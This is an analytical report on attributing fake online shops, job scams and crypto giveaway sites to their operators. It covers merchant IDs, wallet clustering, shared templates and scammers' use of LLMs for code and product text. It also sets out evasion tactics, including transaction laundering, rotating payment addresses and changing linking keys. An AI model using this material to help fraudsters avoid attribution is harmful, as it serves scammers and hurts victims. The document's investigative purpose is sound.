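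NordVPN's *Inside a network of hundreds of fake online stores* (2026) attributes more than 800 shops to one operator and rules out a franchise. Every shop listed the same support email address at a car-parts domain, even if it sold clothes or toys. The shops also shared a registrar and a hash, though NordVPN does not specify what was hashed. The email address is good evidence that the shops have a common source, but it does not rule out a franchise, because a core team could have put the address in its template, and franchisees who never send any goods have little reason to replace it.

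The biggest network of the year is DoppelCart. The German security company nebty noticed the same patterns repeatedly while taking down fake shops for its clients, and searched public website scans for more. *DoppelCart*, by nebty, puts the total at about 119,000 domains, including roughly one in every 37 .shop domains. According to Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026), 96% of the confirmed shops had identical build files, the files made when software converts source code into a form browsers can load. They also used just 27 backends, the systems that hold a shop's products and orders.

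Identical build files are stronger evidence than a similar appearance. Bolster's *One Kit, Two Industries* argues this about another group of fake shops, noting that many unrelated shops use the same commercial designs. But a kit seller could give every customer the same build files, and nebty has cautioned that shared technical features do not prove that a single group runs DoppelCart.

IntelFusions' *Fake shop network behind card theft passes 250,000 sites* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future had counted about 261,700 DoppelCart domains by November. About 40% of the sites, or roughly 105,000, were still online, which is close to the number that eSecurity Planet's *119,000 Fake Shops Are Mimicking Real Brands to Steal Card Details* (2026) gave in September. Most of the difference between the September and November counts may be older shops that had already closed, so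 the higher count doesn't mean that the network had doubled.

Recorded Future also found better evidence of central control. About half the pages in a recent sample contained rules for choosing a payment channel. Most of the rules had Chinese names, including one that translates as "European buyers, small amounts go via TKS". The rules contained lists of website identifiers that were identical on every page, so the shops seem to get them from one central source. More than 100,000 pages also moved from Cloudflare to the same new network from mid-May onwards, which would be unlikely if the customers running them were unrelated. Both findings are equally consistent with a single operator and with a core team that serves franchisees.

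An operator can remove one signal that links its shops but overlook the rest. Sansec, a company that investigates attacks on online shops, described fake shops built with Medusa, the open-source shop software that DoppelCart also uses. About 339 early shops had the same database key. From 30 March 2026, the operator gave each of more than 4,500 new shops its own key, but left the page-styling file and the card-stealing code unchanged. Comparing those files could still connect the new shops to the old ones.

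More than one group can also control a shared server. *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026), by the security company Sicuranext, examines logs from a server on which criminals had built more than a thousand fake shops since July. At least two criminal groups were fighting over the server and had repeatedly hacked each other. Control of a shop there could pass from one group to another while its code, address and domain name stayed the same.

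The server is also the only clear case of AI use among these networks. BogusBazaar had been making fake shops since 2015, long before language models could write them, and none of the reports on it mentions AI. The accounts of the Japanese shops, FraudWear and the 20,000 Sellvia shops don't mention it either. Malwarebytes mentions AI website builders in its article on DoppelCart, but only as background.

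Sicuranext attributes the code behind the thousand shops to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, but the shops were still copies. The criminals copied one master version of the payment site 421 times and a later version 336 times, changing the settings and address for each new site. The fastest site took less than 15 minutes to set up. When they improved the fake payment plugin, they updated 134 sites in under an hour. That would have been much harder if DeepSeek had written different code for every site, so an operator with hundreds of shops has a practical reason to keep them alike.

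## Fake shops traced through their merchant accounts

A fake shop can change its name, code and server in a day, but the shopper's money still has to reach an account. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software advertised in spam emails. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and placed more than 100 orders. Only 13 banks took the money for the 76 orders with transaction data. A shared bank is poor evidence that two shops have a common operator, because a bank has many customers. One bank in Azerbaijan served six of the sales programmes in the study.

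A merchant ID identifies a single customer of a payment processor. *ScamMagnifier* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) collected merchant IDs from thousands of fake shops and asked a large payment processor which other websites had used them.

### Why merchant IDs are hard to replace

When a business signs up with a payment processor such as PayPal, the processor assigns it a merchant ID that the business can't choose or change. Anyone who reaches the payment stage can usually read the ID in the page's code or in the address of the payment page.

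Shared merchant IDs are less likely than shared analytics identifiers to result from copying. Someone who copies a fake shop can leave the old analytics identifier in the code without losing anything, but leaving the old merchant ID would send every payment to the shop's first owner. The exception is a shop set up only to collect card details, whose operator can make money even if no payment goes through.

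Bitaab and colleagues argue that scammers reuse merchant IDs because new ones are hard to get. Processors ask applicants for business details, personal identification and a bank account that they can verify. In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues compared getting a merchant account with replacing other parts of a scam. Domains could cost less than $1 each in bulk, and a virtual server from a host that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks to arrange. Some payment companies let merchants share the company's account, but the researchers found none that would set this up in less than five days, and these companies held back some of the merchant's money in case of problems. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study, during which many of the sales programmes changed banks, but only one of the banks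 they moved to was new to the researchers.

Fraudsters have got around identity checks, however. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, recounts a case the US Federal Reserve used as an example. The fraudsters invented more than 7,000 identities and set up dozens of sham companies with merchant accounts. When a company's account was closed, they created new companies and applied again. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million.

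Scam merchant accounts also seem to be getting more common. Recorded Future identified more than 3,600 of them in 2025, 2.5 times as many as in 2024, although some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. LLMs could make it cheaper to invent a company, since they can write its website and paperwork, but the count doesn't show whether they contributed to the rise. If an operator can afford a new account for every shop, grouping shops by merchant ID won't connect the sites in the campaign.

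Operators also try to keep their merchant accounts open. Bitaab and colleagues found that fake shops often repaid unhappy customers directly or gave them store credit. This kept refunds out of the payment processor's records, where a high refund rate might have drawn attention.

### How the program reaches the payment page

Records of ordinary browsing contain few visits to scam payment pages. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (2025), Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues studied data from a security company's customers and found that only 411,000 (4%) of the 10.1 million IP addresses that visited a shopping scam reached the checkout. An investigator who wants merchant IDs in bulk therefore needs a program that visits the fake shops and goes to the checkout automatically.

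Bitaab and colleagues ran their crawl from May 2023 to June 2024. Each day they took a list of newly registered domains, then waited 14 days before visiting them because many new domains are empty at first. About a fifth of the fake shops they later studied had taken a payment within ten days of registration, before the crawl would have visited them.

Beyond Phish, a classifier that several of the same researchers had built earlier, then flagged the shops that were probably fraudulent. Experts checked 1,000 of the flagged sites and found that 23 were legitimate. At that rate, about 1,075 of the 46,746 shops in the final set would be legitimate.

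The shopping program, Auto-Checkout, controls a web browser. It closes any pop-ups and opens a random link containing a word such as "product". If the product comes in several sizes or colours, the program picks one, then looks for a button labelled "add to cart" or similar. It opens the cart, fills in the forms with a made-up address and presses the checkout button. It records the URL of the payment page and every URL it passed through on the way. It stops before confirming the order, so the 41,863 completed "transactions" in the paper's abstract involved no purchases. The program runs five times for each shop, in case an item is sold out or it presses the wrong button.

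### From 1.2 million domains to 2,790 merchant IDs

Most of the fake shops dropped out before the researchers had an ID to compare.

| Stage | Domains | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Working shopping sites | 1,155,237 | – |
| Classed as fraudulent | 46,746 | 4.0% |
| Checkout completed | 41,863 | 89.6% |
| Merchant ID extracted | 5,278 | 12.6% |
| ID issued by the main processor | 4,484 | 85.0% |

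The paper's breakdown shows that 5,278 is a count of domains, although the abstract and the conference slides by Bitaab and colleagues give it as the number of merchant IDs. The 4,484 domains at the main processor had 2,790 different IDs. The researchers do not name this processor or say how many different IDs they found at the other two.

Only about one in eight completed checkouts produced an ID. To find out why, the researchers looked at 500 sites where the program had failed to get one.

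| Reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The shop took only cards and processed them on its own server | 46.12% |
| An ID was present, but the program missed it | 28.64% |
| The checkout button did not work | 12.15% |
| The shop used an unusual payment method, such as WhatsApp | 9.35% |
| The shop required an account | 3.74% |

These can't be exact shares of 500 sites, because none of them works out to a whole number, but the proportions are probably about right.

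The biggest gap is card payments. When a shop's server handles a card, it sends the details to the banks, and the shopper's browser never receives a merchant ID. Only the banks and card companies could supply the ID, and the researchers had no access to their records. The method also misses scams that ask for cryptocurrency.

Missed IDs are a smaller share of the failures, but if the 500 sites are typical of the 36,585 completed checkouts without an ID, the program missed a readable ID on about 10,500 shops, twice the number where it found one. Better software could recover those IDs.

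The shops in the study also differ from BogusBazaar's, which used WooCommerce. Shopify hosted 58.74% of the study's shops, Wix 19.13% and Squarespace 18.69%, so at most 3.42% could have used WooCommerce. Hosting data is little help in linking shops on these shared platforms, but a merchant ID can link them if the program finds it.

### What the processor's records added

The main processor looked up the IDs in its own records and found 14,394 domains connected to them. The records went back further than the study, so they included shops that had opened before May 2023. They also included shops that had already closed, which a crawler could not have found.

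Ten merchant IDs accounted for 54.55% of the domains (about 7,850), and the largest had 974. The 2,790 IDs averaged 5.2 domains each in the processor's records, compared with 1.6 in the researchers' own data. An investigator without the processor's records would therefore see only a small part of many accounts' activity.

Bitaab and colleagues also report that only 11 IDs, "0.55% of the total", had a single domain. But 11 is 0.39% of 2,790, and would be 0.55% of about 2,000. The count of 11 can't describe the researchers' own data either. If each of the 4,484 domains has just one of the 2,790 IDs, at least 1,096 IDs must have only one domain. The 11 probably come from the processor's longer list, perhaps with some IDs left out, but the paper doesn't explain this.

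That minimum of 1,096 means at least 39% of the IDs would have linked no shops together without the processor's help. More recent data collected outside the processors looks similar. Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) reports 1,800 merchant accounts across 2,500 scam sites in the first half of 2026, or about 1.4 sites per account. Either outsiders were still seeing only a fraction of each account's shops, or accounts with hundreds of shops had become rarer.

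The ten largest IDs probably account for most of the domain pairs that this method groups together. The precision of the grouping therefore depends mainly on whether each of those ten accounts had a single operator, and the paper gives no separate evidence about them.

If the Beyond Phish classifier wrongly flagged an honest shop, the processor would have returned every domain on that merchant's account, and the researchers would have counted them all as fraudulent. The processor confirmed the findings in general terms, but Bitaab and colleagues do not report checking each of the 14,394 domains.

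### How the processor joined merchant IDs

An operator may have several merchant accounts, so the processor also looked for IDs with a common owner. It used three rules:

- If the same person or company had registered two IDs from unrelated domains, the processor joined them. It would not disclose how it established this.
- In a handful of cases, it joined IDs because the domains had the same registration details. The details had to be unique to those domains and also match the processor's internal records.
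- In a few cases, it joined IDs because several payments had passed between the accounts and its experts judged that one owner controlled both.

The second rule is stricter than most of the methods described so far, since a shared registrar or privacy service would not satisfy it. The third rule is easier to get wrong, because two separate scammers might pay each other for advertising or stolen card numbers, and one supplier might receive payments from many scammers. The processor's experts presumably knew this, but outsiders can't check their decisions.

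The rules joined 34 IDs into six groups. Bitaab and colleagues write that the processor linked "the vast majority" of merchant IDs, which seems inconsistent with 34 out of 2,790. They may mean that the first rule accounted for most of the 34.

If each of the six groups and each of the remaining IDs had its own operator, there would be 2,762 operators. The true number is probably lower, because one person can use invented identities to open accounts that appear unrelated. Still, the records show some very large accounts and hardly any connections between accounts, so the paper goes well beyond this evidence when it concludes that the shops are the work of "a coordinated and cunning criminal enterprise".

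### Shops that pay through another domain

A processor can normally see which website sent it a customer. On 263 of the fake shops, the checkout button took the shopper to a different domain, which then sent the payment request. The processor saw only the second domain, which might look like an honest business. Recorded Future calls this kind of concealment transaction laundering and describes it as one of the main ways scam shops avoid detection by the banks that take card payments for merchants.

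The researchers found these detours in the browser's log. A request to a payment page normally includes a "referer" header, which gives the address of the page the visitor came from. If the domain in the header was not the shop's own, the shop had used an intermediary. The paper does not say what total the 263 shops were drawn from, but they would be about 5% of the 5,278 shops that produced an ID.

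The detours make the processor's list of 14,394 domains harder to interpret, because some of those domains may be intermediaries that no shopper would notice, while the shops that sent customers to them are missing. Auto-Checkout records both ends of the detour, so it can connect the shop to the merchant account. The processor has since started running the program itself.

Some shops sent customers to different intermediaries on different visits. A diagram in the researchers' slides shows one shop using three domains, each with its own merchant account. The shop connects three accounts that might otherwise look unrelated, which helps with grouping, but only if the program finds all three. If the shop chose among them at random on each visit, five visits would reveal all three about 62% of the time.

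At DoppelCart, the choice of merchant account depended on the buyer's region and the size of the order. A program that always shops from the same country and buys one cheap item would keep getting the same account from a shop set up this way, however many times it tried. BogusBazaar could also swap its payment pages without changing the shop, so an ID collected one month might be out of date the next.

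### Whether one account means one operator

Two shops with the same merchant ID send money to the same account, which is better evidence of a common operator than shared code or a shared server. But the account's owner may be taking payments for other people.

In April 2025, Recorded Future found a shop at lidlorg.com that impersonated a German discount retailer. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network prey on victims* (2025) connects the shop to a network of 71 probable scam sites, each of which used at least one of twelve merchant accounts. Sites that used more than one account would have helped link the groups of sites that shared each account. But the network could have had one operator or several who worked together through dark-web services, according to a summary by OffSeq, a security website.

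The second possibility is realistic because criminals trade merchant accounts. Recorded Future advises banks to watch dark-web forums for accounts on offer. Someone who rents an account to ten scammers gives all their shops the same merchant ID. The account owner receives the money first, keeps a share and passes on the rest. In that case the ID identifies a supplier, much as the computer name on the RedVDS servers did.

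Sales programmes produce the same pattern without rented accounts. Many of the spammers that Levchenko and colleagues studied worked on commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale, for a programme that provided the shop design and handled the payments. Sites in the same programme nearly always used the same bank. An investigator who traced the payments would have found the programme, but not the individual spammers who brought in customers.

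An account with 974 domains could also belong to a payment company that lets merchants share its account. Its customers could then include unrelated scammers and some honest shops. Bitaab and colleagues do not mention checking for this.

Stolen or invented identities cause a different problem. If a scammer opened an account in someone else's name, the merchant ID would still link the scammer's shops correctly, but the name on the account would lead police to the wrong person.

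A processor could settle many of these cases because it knows which bank account receives the money and who logs in to manage the merchant account. If one merchant ID pays out to a single bank account and the same few devices always log in, a common operator is likely. Regular payments from the bank account to ten different people would suggest a rental or a franchise. The processor may have used such information for its first rule, but it hasn't said so.

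The study could also have tested how well other signals identify operators. The researchers sorted screenshots of the shops into ten groups by appearance and found that many shops used the same pictures. They don't report whether shops with the same merchant ID tended to be in the same group. If those shops did, a shared design would be stronger evidence of a common operator than the copied giveaway sites suggest.

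### Using merchant IDs to warn shoppers

A merchant ID can help detect a scam even if nobody knows who owns the account. Bitaab and colleagues built a browser extension that runs Beyond Phish on a shop and then looks for the shop's merchant ID. If the ID is on a list taken from known fake shops, the extension warns the shopper.

The researchers gave the extension to people they knew professionally, who used it on 497 websites. Three experts then examined each site and judged 86 fraudulent.

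| Method | Fraudulent shops detected (of 86) | Honest shops flagged (of 411) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond Phish alone | 51 (59.30%) | 2 |
| Beyond Phish with merchant IDs | 66 (76.74%) | 2 |
| Netcraft's browser extension | 20 (23.25%) | 1 |

Matching merchant IDs identified 15 of the 35 fake shops that Beyond Phish had missed and added no false alarms. This is good evidence that scammers reuse accounts on shops that look different to a classifier. The test was small, though, and the volunteers may not have visited the same kinds of shops as the general public.

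Two of the paper's counts also seem inconsistent. The researchers write that 17 merchant IDs from sites Beyond Phish had not flagged matched known scams, yet only 15 more sites were detected. Some sites may have had more than one ID, but the researchers don't say so.

The extension missed 20 fake shops because their merchant IDs had no known connection to a scam. A list of known scam accounts can only include an account after someone has found at least one of its shops, so it would never catch a scammer who uses a new account for every shop.

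### Which steps depend on a site's wording

Bitaab and colleagues did not measure how many of the shops used AI-written text. Their method is still a useful test case because we can identify which of its steps a change in wording would affect.

The classifier in Beyond Phish uses many features that don't depend on a shop's wording. These include the domain's age and registrar, the number of followers and likes on the shop's social media accounts, the number of scripts and links to other sites on the page, and whether the social media links work. Rewriting all of the shop's text with an LLM would leave these features unchanged, but using an LLM to write the shop's code could change the number of scripts and links. The researchers also warn that scammers can alter most of the features that such classifiers use.

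*ScamNet* (2025), a newer classifier by the same group, probably depends on wording much more than Beyond Phish does. Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues trained an LLM to recognise fake shops and raised its detection rate from 22.35% to 95.59%. If ScamNet replaced Beyond Phish as the first step, fluent machine-written text might help some shops escape detection before anyone looked for their merchant IDs.

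Auto-Checkout recognises buttons using a fixed list of English phrases, including "add to basket", "buy now" and "proceed to checkout". A shop with buttons in German, or with an unusual English phrase suggested by an LLM, could stop the program before it reached the payment page. Scammers can vary the wording only so much, because shoppers also need to recognise the buttons.

The comparison of merchant IDs doesn't depend on what the shops' pages say or look like. An operator could ask an LLM for a different name, design and set of product descriptions for each of 974 shops, and a shared ID would still connect any of them whose checkout the program could get through. New wording can cause a false split by hiding a shop from the program, but it can't give two unrelated shops the same merchant ID.

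## Job-scam sites and wallet addresses that keep changing

Opening a merchant account requires paperwork and a bank account, but anyone can create a new cryptocurrency address in seconds for free, so an operator who asks for cryptocurrency can give each victim a different one. This makes payment records less useful for linking sites, as job scams show.

In a job scam, or "task" scam, a supposed recruiter offers a few hundred dollars a day for simple online work such as rating products. A "trainer" then helps the victim open an account on a website that imitates a real company, and the displayed balance grows as the victim completes 20 to 40 reviews. To withdraw the money, the victim must first deposit cryptocurrency. The scammers return the first small deposits with a profit, ask for larger ones over weeks or months, and then disappear.

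### How researchers got the addresses

Abisheka Pitumpe and Amir Rahmati of Stony Brook University built *Anansi*, a system that answers job-scam messages and pretends to cooperate until it gets a payment address. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they collected 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers. Nearly all the numbers came from two public websites where people report scams.

Anansi contacted the numbers as if it were replying to the job offer. An LLM wrote the replies as an invented victim with an address, a job and a date of birth. The LLM kept the same persona when a conversation moved from text messages to Telegram, or when one scammer handed the victim to another. A person took over if the replies began to sound artificial.

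The researchers got replies from 1,901 of the scammers they contacted. When a scammer sent a link to a site, software opened an account there and took screenshots. Victims had to ask the site's "customer support" for a payment address, so the researchers used scripts and Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find the support chat and ask. The researchers stopped replying once they had an address. They collected 205 different Bitcoin addresses and 149 Ethereum addresses, which had taken in about $12.3 million.

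### Grouping by contact details and servers

The researchers first looked for exact matches. One domain that imitated the furniture retailer Structube came up in conversations with 13 scammers, and another domain came up in conversations with 12. The most common Telegram usernames appeared only four times each. The 13 scammers could be 13 recruiters in one office or one person using 13 phones. Either way, the match links recruiters to one site, and two sites are linked only if the same recruiter sends victims to both.

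The server analysis covered 135 sites on 80 IP addresses. Twelve sites shared an address at a hosting company in Japan. Eleven shared one at Cloudflare, which is much weaker evidence of a common operator. Pitumpe and Rahmati acknowledge that even the 12 sites hosted in Japan may share only a lenient host.

Redirects made some connected sites look separate. One domain showed a "website under maintenance" notice, but when the researchers reloaded the page, a script sent the browser to a working scam site. Each visit ended at a different web address. Ten victims of the same operator could report ten addresses, and a graph with a separate point for each address would show ten campaigns instead of one.

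The redirects could still be linked because every destination was a subdomain of one of two registered domains, the two domains shared an IP address, and the login page was always in the same place on the site. An investigator can correct the false split by recording each redirect and grouping the destinations by registered domain. Recording the redirects requires a real browser, since a program that only downloads the page never runs the script. The researchers call the redirection technique "domain fronting", although that term usually refers to disguising the destination of an encrypted connection.

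### Grouping by page design and message text

The design comparison covered 218 sites, 42 of which had the same homepage. Within that group, 24 sites also shared an invitation page, 23 a notifications page and 15 a cashback page. Shared pages that only registered users can see are slightly better evidence of a common operator than a shared homepage, because a casual copier might never reach them. But someone who bought the whole template would have them all.

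The largest design therefore accounts for 19% of the sites. The 87% baseline from 2020 covered only giveaway sites. The largest design in that collection also made up 19% of all 7,000 sites. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different kinds of scam, but it gives no sign that scam sites became more varied once chatbots were available.

The messages were also repetitive. Before comparing them, Pitumpe and Rahmati removed the names of people and brands, which scammers swap in and out of the same text. The largest group then contained 600 identical opening messages. Later stages followed a script too:

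| Stock message | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Confirms a "training code" and asks for the victim's name and age | 113 |
| Offers a 60-minute introductory training | 93 |
| Promises a $10 bonus for registering on the "workbench" | 88 |

Anyone who receives an opening message can copy it, so matching opening messages are weak evidence of a common operator. Matching training messages are somewhat stronger evidence because fewer outsiders see them. But separate groups could still buy the same script, or a worker could take it from one employer to the next.

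Removing names from the messages makes templates easier to find, but it may also remove a useful clue for linking scams. The name "Jasmine Martine" appeared 312 times, and an invented recruiter's name may be more specific to one group than the rest of the message. The researchers don't report whether messages with her name led to the same sites.

Some job scammers were already using LLMs when this study began. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), published that February, describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were used to translate messages between Urdu and English. In June, OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) described another operation, also probably in Cambodia, that generated recruitment messages in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. An outsider comparing the wording would probably have split that operation into separate groups by language, but OpenAI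 could see which accounts had generated the messages.

Pitumpe and Rahmati's data show that stock messages were still common when scammers could easily have varied them. The study did not measure how much of the text came from an LLM. Reuse doesn't rule one out, because a scammer can have an LLM write one good message and then paste it 600 times.

### How wallet clustering works

Wallet clustering is a way to infer which cryptocurrency addresses have the same owner. A blockchain publicly records payments between addresses, but not who controls them. One wallet can hold many addresses, each with its own private key, the secret code needed to spend the money there.

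The most common way to link Bitcoin addresses is the multi-input rule. Suppose one victim pays 0.3 bitcoin to address A and another pays 0.4 to address B. To send 0.6 to an exchange, the scammer's wallet has to combine the two payments, so the transaction lists both A and B as inputs. The rule is to assume that A and B have one owner, because spending from both requires both private keys. If B later appears as an input alongside address C, A, B and C form a connected component, like websites linked by shared email addresses.

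The remaining 0.1 bitcoin, less a fee, returns to the scammer as change, often at a new address. Bitcoin doesn't mark which output is the change, so investigators who want to add that address to the group have to guess. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) notes that researchers lacked the data to check how often such guesses were right.

The multi-input rule works well on ordinary users. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) describes a test on 37,585 wallets whose contents had leaked through a software flaw. On average, the rule linked 69% of a wallet's addresses. Harrigan and Fretter's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) attributes the rule's success mainly to people reusing addresses and combining money from several addresses when they could have avoided it, but a careful scammer can give up both habits.

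The rule can also cause false merges. Several people can build one joint transaction, which hides whose money went where, and the rule would treat them all as one owner. Exchanges cause a similar problem because they hold the private keys for their customers' deposit addresses and spend from many of them at once.

The multi-input rule can group too many addresses together or too few, and a study of fake technical support shows both errors for a single scammer. In *Conning the Crypto Conman*, Acharya, Saad and colleagues (2024) posed on Twitter as people who had lost access to their cryptocurrency wallets, and more than 9,000 scammers responded. One scammer controlled two Bitcoin addresses. The rule put the first in a group of thousands, probably an exchange's, and left the second on its own.

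Lubbertsen and colleagues tested Chainalysis against police records and found that it seldom named the wrong owner but missed many addresses. It missed the most at BestMixer, a service built to break the links between addresses and their owners. Thomson Reuters puts Chainalysis's coverage at about 25% for BestMixer, 79% for Hansa and 95% for Wall Street Market.

The multi-input rule doesn't work on Ethereum, because an ordinary transaction has only one sender. This matters for job scams because Ethereum addresses received 96% of the money in the Anansi data.

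### Addresses that stay on their own

Pitumpe and Rahmati asked one scammer for a payment address several times and got a different one each time. The scammer said each address was valid for 30 minutes. The researchers concluded that shared addresses may not be a reliable way to identify connected operations.

This scammer's practice does not seem to have been universal. The same study found that nine scammers gave out the same Ethereum address, which had 5,090 transactions and had received about $2.1 million, so it had clearly been in use for much longer than half an hour. The 30 minutes may only have been the time a victim had to pay before the address went back into a pool for someone else.

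Bitcoin addresses seem to have been more disposable. The totals and averages in the paper imply that only about 94 of the 205 Bitcoin addresses had received money, compared with about 148 of the 149 Ethereum addresses. If a scammer created an address just for the researchers, it would have stayed empty because the researchers never paid. The multi-input rule can't group an empty address, since it has nothing to spend.

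Among the addresses that earned the most, reuse was common. The paper lists the top 20 for each currency, and 16 of those 40 addresses belonged to more than one domain. Some of the matches form chains:

- An Ethereum address links a fake site for the retailer Target to a site on an unrelated-looking domain.
- A Bitcoin address links the same fake Target site to two imitations of the fashion retailer SSENSE.
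- Another Bitcoin address links one of those imitations to a third.

Three addresses together connect five sites, although no single address appears on all five. These were the busiest addresses, so such links are probably rarer across the full set of 354. Even so, one repeated address is enough to link two sites, so an operator who rotates addresses has to avoid every overlap.

Giveaway scammers also changed addresses. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,309 payments to scams advertised on Twitter in 2022 and on YouTube in 2023 and early 2024. The Twitter scams averaged about ten payments per address, while the YouTube scams averaged only 2.4. In Chainalysis data, 145 of 166 Bitcoin addresses were the only member of their multi-input group.

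Liu and colleagues thought the scammers were deliberately avoiding clustering. That is plausible, but an address can also stay unclustered when the scammer isn't trying to avoid it. If three victims pay into one address and the scammer spends all the money at once, all three inputs to the transaction come from that address, so the rule has no other address to link it to. In both cases, the rule would make an operator with 50 addresses look like 50 separate people.

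### Where shared addresses did link sites

Tracing was more successful for the celebrity giveaway sites that DomainTools described in 2026. Only about 11 of the 60 initial domains were live and displayed a wallet address that DomainTools could extract, but a shared Ethereum address still helped it find a second set of sites.

DomainTools also traced the money in two Bitcoin wallets from different giveaway sites. The wallets had received about 1.5 bitcoin in total, almost all of it from one address with only six transactions. An exchange's address would normally have far more transactions, so this is good evidence that one operator funded both wallets. Money from both wallets also ended up at the same address.

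An address that had received money from the first wallet later sent 0.00006 bitcoin to the second. DomainTools put more weight on this third connection than on the other two, calling it "definitive on-chain proof" of a link between the scams. It is the weakest of the three, because anyone can send a few dollars to an address without its owner's permission.

The scammer apparently moved this money around to make the wallets look busy to potential victims. Giveaway scammers therefore have a reason to keep using an address, since a new one has no payment history. Some of the addresses also began with "1musk", which takes extra computing time to generate. A job scammer who hands out addresses in a private chat has less reason to reuse them.

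Such self-payments can also inflate loss estimates. Pitumpe and Rahmati excluded payments that looked like refunds and transfers between addresses they knew about, but they could not exclude top-ups from unknown addresses. Some of the $12.3 million may therefore be the scammers' own money.

Reused addresses were even more useful on the dark web, where sites hide their servers and have no registration records. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* grouped 1,396 of 2,564 illicit sites into 66 campaigns by adding one kind of evidence at a time.

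| Evidence added | Campaigns | Sites linked |
|---|---|---|
| Payment addresses shown on the sites | 77 | 1,189 |
| Known addresses that appear as inputs to one transaction | 79 | 1,245 |
| Payments between known addresses | 72 | 1,249 |
| Shared email addresses | 67 | 1,395 |
| Shared IP addresses or registrant names | 66 | 1,396 |

The displayed addresses accounted for 85% of the linked sites. The multi-input rule added only 4%, because 784 of the 1,189 addresses had never been part of a transaction. More than half the campaigns (36) used a single Bitcoin address for all their sites.

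In this study, one address also appeared on 69 sites that claimed to sell everything from weapons to counterfeit money. According to a Twitter post the researchers found, a fraudster had stolen the address from another dark-web user. If so, the address might correctly link the thief's sites to each other, but tracing payments made before the theft would lead to the wrong person.

Two sites that give victims the same address probably have a common operator, unless the address belongs to an exchange or a payment agent. An operator may also use different addresses on different sites, and the multi-input rule will often fail to link them.

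### What an exchange or payment company can see

Outside researchers usually lose track of money when it enters an exchange. The exchange pools its customers' funds, so money can arrive at one address and leave from another, and only the exchange's own records connect the two. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) describes how launderers exploit this with "pass-through" accounts, which receive money and promptly send it on without trading it.

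In the complaint, prosecutors seek to confiscate about $225 million in Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. They connect the money to more than 430 suspected victims of investment scams. TRM Labs' *US DOJ Announces Largest Ever Seizure of Funds Related to Crypto Scams* summarises the evidence from 144 accounts at the exchange OKX. The account holders often logged in from the same devices and had similar email addresses. They had also submitted Vietnamese identity documents, with photographs taken in the same setting. These details don't appear on a blockchain, and they would still link the accounts if every payment had gone to a new address.

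In the DomainTools case, one scam wallet and the wallet that paid it had both used the same Binance address. DomainTools read this as a scammer moving money between two Binance accounts, but many Binance customers share that address, so only Binance could confirm it.

Payment companies can add information that outside researchers lack. Acharya and colleagues, two of whom worked at PayPal, gave the company 101 email addresses that scammers had used to request payment. PayPal found another 294 accounts linked to those scammers, which it had restricted for similar fraud. It did not explain how it made the links, so outsiders can't judge how many are correct. PayPal also found that four of its customers had sent cryptocurrency to wallets on the researchers' list.

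Exchanges can also see the victims' side of the payments. In the giveaway data from Liu and colleagues, 58% of payments came from exchanges. An exchange could ask the customers who sent those payments which website gave them the address. Their answers could connect dozens of addresses to one site, even if the scammer used each address only once.

As with rented merchant accounts, whoever controls the exchange accounts may not run the scam sites. A professional launderer could open 144 accounts for several unrelated scam operators, and the exchange would still need to trace where the launderer sent each operator's share.

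## Fake shops with machine-written product descriptions

A shared merchant ID or wallet address can link two shops regardless of the text on their pages. Shared wording used to help link them too, because scammers copied text from site to site. In July 2024, Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down fraudulent websites, noticed fake shops whose operators were using LLMs to write or reword product descriptions. Some had pasted in the model's entire reply, including remarks meant for the operator.

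Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024) gives several examples of machine-written product pages. A shop that imitated the clothing brand Anti Social Social Club mentioned the AI model's last knowledge update on a product page. An unlicensed pharmacy described the anaesthetic Ketaset in an outline that "should give you a good starting point". Another pharmacy's page for Xanax warned readers about fake pharmacies. Netcraft suggests that nobody caught these lines because checking so many pages by hand costs too much, and because some operators don't speak the language of their victims.

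### A lower bound

Netcraft found 3.95 times as many sites with AI-generated text in August 2024 as in March. In July the number rose from 165 to 450 domains a day. (The article dates the lower figure to 1 January, apparently a slip for 1 July.) Netcraft says no change in its detection methods influenced the July figures.

The article attributes the July spike to one operator of fake shops, but later says these shops accounted for 30% of the rise. If the 30% figure is right, this operator added about 85 domains a day and everyone else added about 200.

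Netcraft describes the sites as "clear-cut cases", so its count is a lower bound. It usually misses sites whose operators delete the chatbot's remarks or use a model that doesn't produce any. If one AI-written scam site in ten contained an obvious slip, a count of 450 sites a day would imply 4,500 AI-written scam sites a day. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it can change. One careless operator with a thousand shops would raise the count even if the use of AI stayed the same. The 3.95-fold rise is good evidence that scammers were using LLMs on thousands of sites by the summer of 2024, but a poor measure of how fast the practice was growing.

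A second Netcraft figure from that year is weaker evidence about AI because it counts every fake store, whether or not an LLM wrote its text. Netcraft's *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* (2024) reports a 110% rise in domains hosting fake stores from August to October, and credits LLMs with powering it. But the number also rose by 135% before the 2023 holidays, and Netcraft first saw an LLM-written product description in July 2024. "We see this every year," Will Barnes, an engineering lead at Netcraft, told E-Commerce Times (2024).

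### Leftover phrases as linking signals

Unrelated scammers who use the same chatbot will get the same stock phrases. If two shops mention a "last knowledge update", their operators probably both used an LLM, but an investigator can conclude little else.

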